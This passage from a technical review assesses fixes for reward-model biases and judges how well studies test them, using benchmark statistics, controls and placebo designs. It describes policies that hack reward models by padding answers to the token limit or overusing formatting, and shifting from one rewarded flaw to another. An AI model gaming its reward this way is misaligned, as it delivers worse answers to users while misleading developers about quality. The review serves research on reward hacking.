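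The reversal also occurred under GRPO, and in a repeat in which all the reward models started with the same spread of scores. Looking for an explanation afterwards, Wang and colleagues found that the gap grew most in policies that had moved furthest from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Policies moved furthest when the edit lowered the value of headers, and in those cases the number of headers fell by two to three times the forecast amount. But changes in the five measured features can't account for the growing gap, so the policies must also have changed in some way that wasn't measured. Valued at their original rates, the measured changes should have narrowed the gap by 0.01 standard deviations on average, but it widened by 0.12.

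These edits were designed for measurement, and some of them made the reward model worse when judged against the gold reward. Deleting headers and bold text from answers lowered the gold reward by 0.31 standard deviations but the original reward by only 0.17, so an edit that only reduced the value of headers moved the reward model further from the gold one. The gold models also have faults. In other tests, several Skywork-Reward-V2 models scored padded answers too low, which may have exaggerated the loss when answers grew longer.

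The three better reward models kept their early ranking to the end. All of them raised the gold reward and narrowed the gap, and the model trained on 80,000 pairs produced the largest gain (0.27 standard deviations). They also made answers longer and more heavily formatted, so more style in a policy's answers doesn't always mean the reward model has got worse. None of the three lowered the value of headers. Repairs meant to make a reward model value a feature less are closer to the edits whose ranking reversed.

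The forecast was also less reliable for quality than for the gap in a retrospective test on 13 earlier patches, including length penalties and audits by a stronger judge. Its rankings of the patches correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with their effects on the gap, but at only 0.28 to 0.51 with their effects on gold reward. A patch can narrow the gap by lowering the original reward without improving the answers.

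### From one rewarded flaw to another

The two excluded reward models both lowered the value of headers and raised the value of closing summaries. By step 200, 48 and 30 per cent of answers from the policies trained on them had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under the placebo. Nobody had edited either reward model to favour length. Two other models raised the value of both summaries and headers, and answer length did not grow uncontrollably. It seems that combining a lower value for headers with a higher value for summaries mattered, because policies with less to gain from headers earned more reward from long answers.

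The edits also added a reward for summaries, so this case doesn't cleanly show a repair pushing a policy into a new flaw. With the two models included, the covariance predictor still explained 83 per cent of the changes, while the price predictor's share fell to 15 per cent.

Wang and colleagues later separated the two effects by making one reward model that rewarded headers and lists more and another that rewarded them less by the same amount, with nothing else changed. They trained policies on each for 400 steps with three strengths of KL penalty. The table compares the results for the weakest and strongest penalties with the placebo.

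| KL penalty | Value of headers and lists | Change in length (tokens) | Change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | Higher | +99 | −0.13 |
| 0.00125 | Lower | +261 | −0.48 |
| 0.02 | Higher | +23 | −0.02 |
| 0.02 | Lower | −3 | −0.01 |

Under the weakest KL penalty, the policy trained with a lower reward for formatting used slightly more formatting at first. After about 150 steps, its formatting fell quickly and its answers grew until every one reached the token limit. With a penalty 16 times as strong, formatting also fell, but length and gold reward hardly changed. A strong KL penalty can therefore keep a policy from replacing one flaw with another, at least for 400 steps. The experiment also weakened the earlier explanation for the reversal, because policies again moved further when the edit lowered a feature's value, but their gold reward did not fall correspondingly.

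The penalty affects how far a policy eventually moves more than how fast it moves at first. In another set of runs, which made formatting more valuable, quadrupling the penalty cut the final change by nearly half but left the initial rate of change about the same. Short trials with weak and strong penalties can therefore look similar, even if the policies later end up far apart.

Tests of actual repairs offer little evidence of substitution. When Shinoda and colleagues corrected GRM for length, the Gemma policy's answers became shorter, but the average number of exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.50 to 0.66 with the penalty and to 0.62 with the regression. The corrected labels favoured exclamation marks less than the uncorrected ones had, and the average didn't rise with FsfairX, so a few answers with many exclamation marks may explain the increase. Liu and colleagues had their judge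 mark unsupported confidence, needless length and sycophancy, but they published results only for the last two. Their results therefore don't show whether the policies trained on BiasReducer's reward became more confident as their answers became shorter.

The covariance predictor offers a cheap way to look for such side effects. Removing a bias direction from the reward head changes an answer's score by −α(w·v)(v·h), so the forecast for any feature f is

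change in f ≈ −κα(w·v) × average over prompts of Cov(f, v·h)

The policy should shift on every feature that varies with v·h among its own answers, whatever the developer called the direction. Wang and colleagues did not test edits of this kind, but their method needs only about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, scored by both reward models. They advise repeating the calculation during training. After 400 steps with the middle KL penalty, 0.005, the reward model edited to value formatting less gave formatted answers *more* reward than the placebo did, because the policy's answers had become so different from those used for the forecast.

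## What would show that a fix is not specific to one benchmark?

A fix probably isn't specific to one benchmark if it still helps on answers that other people or models wrote, reduces accuracy only slightly where the longer answer is better, and improves a policy trained on the repaired reward. The evidence is more convincing if the developers chose every setting before seeing the test results. None of the main studies of edits and reweighted data meets all of these conditions.

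### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

After a fix, a reward model may score higher on a targeted test set without judging answers better. It may have learned accidental features of the test pairs, patterns typical of the language model that wrote the flawed answers, or a general bias against long answers. Ruling out each of these explanations requires a different test.

| Evidence of improvement | Explanation it helps to exclude | Explanation that remains |
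|---|---|---|
| New pairs built in the same way | The fix works only on the answers used to build it | It detects habits of the model that wrote the flawed answers |
| Flaws the fix did not target | It recognises only the flaws in its examples | The same habits, if the same model wrote these answers too |
| A benchmark from other authors | It depends on one rewriting model or one team's labels | It dislikes long answers, if the longer answer is usually worse here too |
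| Natural answers judged by people | It responds to traces of rewriting | The same dislike, unless people preferred the longer answer in many pairs |
| Other reward models | It exploits a quirk of one reward model | It fails on the answers that a policy learns to write |
| A policy trained on the repaired reward | It helps only on answers that no policy writes | The judge of the policy's answers shares the bias |

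HARVE's results show why a developer needs more than one test. GPT-5-mini wrote all the flawed legal answers in RewardHackBench, so an edit that only penalised GPT-5-mini's phrasing should help with every legal flaw, including those it didn't target. Liu and colleagues' published category totals show that accuracy rose by 24 points on the targeted flaws but fell by about 1.4 points on the untargeted legal ones. The reward models started at about 90 per cent on the untargeted legal flaws, so they had some room to improve. Penalising GPT-5-mini's phrasing is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gain.

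The same calculation also shows losses that don't appear in the average over all untargeted flaws. RM-Mistral lost nearly 6 points on the untargeted legal flaws, and FsfairX lost more than 4. In the separate test of whole directions, the targeted gain was smaller, at 16.7 points, but accuracy on the untargeted flaws rose by 2.1 points, so the strength of the main edits may explain the losses.

RewardHackBench's general pairs come from LLMBar, another team's test of whether judges detect answers that don't follow the instruction. On these 419 pairs, HARVE raised average accuracy by 2.6 points. Accuracy rose 5.7 points on off-topic answers but fell 1.1 points on answers whose style hides a lack of substance. Two of the eight reward models gained 17 and 18 points on the off-topic answers, while the other six gained 1.8 on average. HARVE seems to correct the flaws in its examples much better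 than other flaws.

Natural pairs avoid the problem of rewriting, but testing on those in Arena-StyleConflict can't rule out that a reward model has a blanket dislike of length, because voters preferred the shorter answer in every pair. To build the set, Liu and colleagues took pairs from a public collection and discarded those in which voters had chosen the longer, more heavily formatted answer. Testing on the discarded pairs as well would be easy, and would show whether BiasReducer had made the reward models fairer or had only reversed their preference.

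Success on several reward models is more persuasive when the models have little in common. HARVE was tested on eight models from five families, and two of those models were also among the five used to test BiasReducer. It also matters whether the fix is reused or recomputed for each model. HARVE and BiasReducer compute a new edit each time, so their results show whether the method generalises. Patterning reused one set of training weights on three other models, which tests whether the fix itself transfers.

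Even training a policy on the edited reward model can give misleading results if the edit changes the scale of the scores. Fein and colleagues report that removing the uncertainty direction from one Skywork reward model reduced the average gap between right and wrong answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2. In reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty, dividing every reward by four has the same effect on the best policy as making the penalty four times as strong. The policy might then hack the reward less only because it stayed closer to its starting point. BiasReducer's training runs largely avoid this problem because they use GRPO, which divides by the spread of the scores. With other algorithms, researchers should rescale the edited scores before comparing policies.

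### Did the test influence the fix?

A test result is too favourable if the researchers used the test to build or tune the fix. This can happen even when no test answer appears in the training data.

Liu and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose the edit strength for HARVE. In the main text, they write that they balanced high accuracy on the targeted flaws against performance on RM-Bench. In an appendix, they write that they used only the 79 legal pairs of the development split, and that the RM-Bench results are out of sample. If the first account is right, those results can't show that the edit is harmless, because the team would have avoided any strength that visibly lowered performance on RM-Bench.

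The 79 pairs cover eight flaws, so each reward model's three or four targets had only about 30 to 40 pairs between them. A single pair therefore changes the score by about 3 points, which makes it hard to choose between strengths such as 1.10 and 1.25. Reporting the results at a strength chosen using only the 79 pairs would settle the question.

BiasReducer's team took more care over shared prompts, removing about 10,000 of 77,004 source pairs because the pair had the same prompt as a test item or shared 13 consecutive words with one. But the method chose its edits using the unlabelled test answers (a *transductive* setting). This doesn't reveal which answers are correct, but it lets the method adapt to each test set. Choosing the edits on half of the answers and testing on the other half would remove this concern, and would probably change little. With 200 examples from each part of JudgeBiasBench,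 the method made the same choice as with the full set in 97 per cent of trials.

The settings of BiasReducer's autoencoder matter more. By default it keeps half the numbers in its list and sets the rest to zero. When the team made it keep only a quarter, BiasReducer-M's average gain fell from 18.0 to 7.4 points on Arena-StyleConflict and from 6.9 to 1.7 on JudgeBiasBench. If they chose half after seeing results like these, the published gains partly reflect that choice.

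For patterning, Wang and colleagues openly and deliberately took both their targets and their main test from RM-Bench. The gain on the Hard split shows that the weights can move a reward model towards a chosen target. Evidence of a broader effect has to come from RewardBench 2, which the team also consulted when choosing targets and strengths.

The training data may also overlap with RM-Bench. The team trained on the same public collection that BiasReducer used, and removed only 2,504 pairs, all damaged by truncation. BiasReducer's filter had matched about 13 per cent of that collection to its three test sets, including the Hard split of RM-Bench. A training pair that shares a prompt with RM-Bench could receive an unusually large weight, because the weights depend on how closely a pair's loss moves with the benchmark's.

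Wang and colleagues could test whether their fix is specific to RM-Bench by removing the overlapping pairs, calculating the weights from one half of the prompts and testing on the second half. A gain on the second half would rule out memorised items as the cause, but the gain could still depend on the habits of GPT-4o, which wrote most of the answers in both halves.

Shinoda and colleagues tuned CIRM on 500 RewardBench pairs, comparing 100 combinations of settings. The remaining RewardBench pairs can expose settings that suit only those 500, but they share any quirk of the whole benchmark, such as the different formats of its right and wrong maths answers, so RM-Bench is the better check. The team chose to replace the neurons' activity with the median, rather than with zero or the activity for the other answer, because the median did best on reward-model benchmarks. They don't specify which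 pairs they used for that decision.

Picking the best of many settings produces an apparent gain even when none of them works. If each setting changed 2 per cent of the verdicts at random, accuracy on 500 pairs would typically shift by about 0.6 points, and the best of 100 independent settings would appear to gain about 1.6 points. Real settings overlap, so the apparent gain would be smaller. On the other RewardBench pairs, CIRM improved overall accuracy by 0.17 points for GRM and 0.12 for FsfairX, or about three or four pairs each.

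Fein and colleagues avoided most of these problems by fixing the edit strength at 1 everywhere except in their test of confidence labels. They built the length direction from school mathematics and measured the damage on RewardBench 2, which has different authors and covers other subjects. They also checked whether the uncertainty edit affected preferences about uncertainty on that benchmark. In 257 cases where the edit changed which answer a reward model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the old ones 2.40, so the direction still tracked uncertainty outside the data used to find it.

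Their best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval is a weaker test of transfer because the team built new length directions from 293 other AlpacaEval prompts. The results therefore don't show whether the direction from school mathematics works for open-ended chat.

### How small a loss can a test detect?

When the same items test a reward model before and after a repair, only the verdicts that change affect the comparison. Count each change from wrong to right as +1, each change from right to wrong as −1, and every other item as 0. The average of these numbers is the change in accuracy. If the gains and losses roughly cancel, its standard error is

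√(share of changed verdicts / number of items)

The 95 per cent range extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured change. If a repair changes 10 per cent of the verdicts on RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts, the standard error is √(0.10 / 1,865), or 0.73 points. The range is then about ±1.4 points, and it is much wider on smaller tests.

| Test | Items | Verdicts changed (assumed) | 95 per cent range (points) |
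|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, all domains | 1,865 | 10% | ±1.4 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 160 | 10% | ±4.9 |
| RM-Bench, one comparison per chat prompt | 129 | 10% | ±5.5 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 1,000 | 40% | ±3.9 |
| One legal flaw in RewardHackBench | 70 | 20% | ±10.5 |

BiasReducer's 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict is far larger than chance would explain, and so are HARVE's largest gains on single flaws. A 5-point loss on one untargeted legal flaw would be indistinguishable from chance, because five of the eight legal flaws have only 70 test pairs each. If a fix changed 10 per cent of verdicts, narrowing the range of chance variation to ±1 point would take about 3,800 items.

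The formula assumes independent items. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons from the same six answers to each prompt, so its 11,943 comparisons contain much less information than 11,943 independent ones would. It is safer to average the results for each prompt and calculate the error across prompts.

Researchers rarely publish the share of changed verdicts, although it is easy to calculate. Fein and colleagues examined 257 changes that the uncertainty edit caused in their five reward models. If those were all the changes, the share was just under 3 per cent, and the range for a single model on RewardBench 2 would be about ±0.8 points.

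### Is a five-point margin small enough?

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are compatible with no change, so finding no significant loss may only mean that the test was too small to detect one. A fix passes a *non-inferiority test* only if the data rule out a loss larger than a margin the researchers chose beforehand. This is the right kind of test for a claim that a fix does no serious harm, but the result means little if the margin is too wide.

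Fein and colleagues set the margin at 5 points because that was roughly the difference between the first and fifth reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. A repair could therefore erase the best model's lead over the fifth and still count as harmless. If a repair changes 10 per cent of verdicts, the largest plausible loss (the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent range) is 1.2 points above the measured loss, so a repair with a measured loss of 3.7 points would pass.

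The measured losses were much smaller. The published averages show a loss of 0.8 points from the length edit, while the scores for individual models imply a loss nearer 1.0. These figures are more informative than knowing that the edit passed the test.

The average also includes DeBERTa, which scored close to chance before the edit. An edit could erase everything DeBERTa had learned and still stay within the 5-point margin, so DeBERTa's result is no evidence that the edit is safe for a capable reward model.

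A 2-point margin would distinguish between the newer models, again assuming that 10 per cent of verdicts change. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model would pass because its measured loss was zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 would fail because its measured loss was 1.9 points and its true loss could plausibly be 3.1. A 5-point margin would be less useful to a developer because both models would pass.

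The margin should reflect how much accuracy a developer would give up for the repair, and it should apply to each domain as well as to the average. RewardBench 2 has too few prompts in its smaller domains for a strict margin. Instruction following has 160 prompts, so a true loss of about 4 points would be plausible even if the measured loss were zero.

### Controls worth demanding

A random edit is the most useful missing control for changes to the reward head. It matters most on test sets where the reward model starts below chance, because almost any disturbance will then raise its score. The five unrepaired models averaged 32.8 per cent on Arena-StyleConflict, so random guessing would have raised that average by 17.2 points. BiasReducer-M raised it by 18.0 points, to 50.8 per cent.

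BiasReducer did more than add noise. It kept the loss on ordinary preference pairs within 2 points and raised one model, InternLM2-7B, from 50.7 to 69.6 per cent, which noise alone wouldn't do. But a moderate disturbance could explain part of the gain in the models that started well below 50 per cent, and testing a random edit would show how much.

The random edit has to move the reward head as far as the real one does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the reward head, while HARVE's directions had an average cosine of 0.24. Removing a random direction at the same strength would therefore move the head only about a fifteenth as far, and would look harmless simply because the edit was so small.

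Liu and colleagues ran two comparisons that partly serve this purpose. Editing along the directions the autoencoder uses to rebuild its input hardly improved the reward models, but that may be because those edits hardly changed the head. They also repeated the method with an ordinary autoencoder, whose numbers tracked the named features poorly. With that autoencoder, a single edit gained 4.4 points on RM-Bench Hard, against 6.2 for the full method, but only 1.1 on JudgeBiasBench, against 6.0. Much of the gain on RM-Bench Hard therefore doesn't depend on identifying the right feature.

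HARVE needs a different control, because it builds its directions from pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly. The researchers could take the same number of wrongly ranked pairs from ordinary preference data, compute a direction in the same way, and remove it at the same strength. If this reduced the targeted flaws almost as much as HARVE does, the benefit would come from correcting the head on mistakes of any kind.

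When a fix involves retraining, the placebo should too. The study that forecast the effects of reward-model edits did this by retraining one model to keep its old preferences. For patterning, a good placebo would shuffle the weights among the training pairs, which would keep the same spread of weights and share of reversed labels but break the weights' connection with RM-Bench. If RewardBench 2 scores fell as much with shuffled weights as with the real fifteen-loss target, disrupting the training data would explain the 4.3-point loss. If they fell much less, overfitting to RM-Bench would look more likely.

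The competing methods should also be tuned equally. Shinoda and colleagues searched 100 combinations of settings for CIRM but ran the length penalty and the regression with their published settings. The length penalty still scored higher overall on RM-Bench for both reward models. HARVE's team tried edit strengths from 0 to 3 but used one learning rate for all the fine-tuning baselines, which differed only in their mix of data.

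Repeated runs matter because training is noisy. With patterning's milder three-loss target, Hard accuracy rose by 10.8 points in a single run, but Wang and colleagues found an average rise of 9.2 over five runs, with a standard error of 0.7. Even the unrepaired model scored 74.0 on RewardBench 2 in the single run and averaged 77.4 over the five, a gap larger than most of the losses under discussion. Editing the reward head involves no training run, but researchers can recompute the edit from different samples of the example pairs. This is especially important for HARVE, where some directions come from only three pairs.

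Results at one strength can also mislead. With BiasReducer's single edit, GRM-8B gained 1.8 points on RM-Bench Hard at a strength of 0.5 and 22.8 points at a strength of 1. Testing a full range of strengths would show where the gain begins and how ordinary accuracy changes there. Readers could then compare how much two methods gain for the same loss of ordinary accuracy.

The table sets out how the main studies compare on these checks. A dash means that the study's main results don't include the check.

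| Check | HARVE | BiasReducer | Patterning | Probes | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs of the same kind | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | Yes |
| Benchmark from other authors | LLMBar; RM-Bench Hard, possibly used for tuning | RM-Bench Hard and JudgeBiasBench | RewardBench 2, consulted during tuning | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
| Natural pairs judged by people | 100 LLMBar pairs, pooled with others | 1,000, all favouring the shorter answer | — | — | — |
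| Pairs where the longer answer is better | — | Only within the source data | RM-Bench Easy | Padded correct answers | RM-Bench Easy |
| Reward models | 8 | 5 | 4, sharing one set of weights | 5 | 2 |
| Effect on a policy's answers | — | GRPO and best-of-N | — | Best-of-N | DPO |
| Data used to choose settings | Conflicting accounts | Source labels and unlabelled test answers | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | Strength fixed in most tests | 500 RewardBench pairs |
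| Closest thing to a placebo | Removing style only | Ordinary autoencoder | Weights based on length alone | — | — |
| Repeated runs | — | 2 for some results | 5 | — | — |
| Results at several strengths | Yes, from 0 to 3 | Yes, for single edits | Yes, for the three-loss target | Confidence labels only | — |
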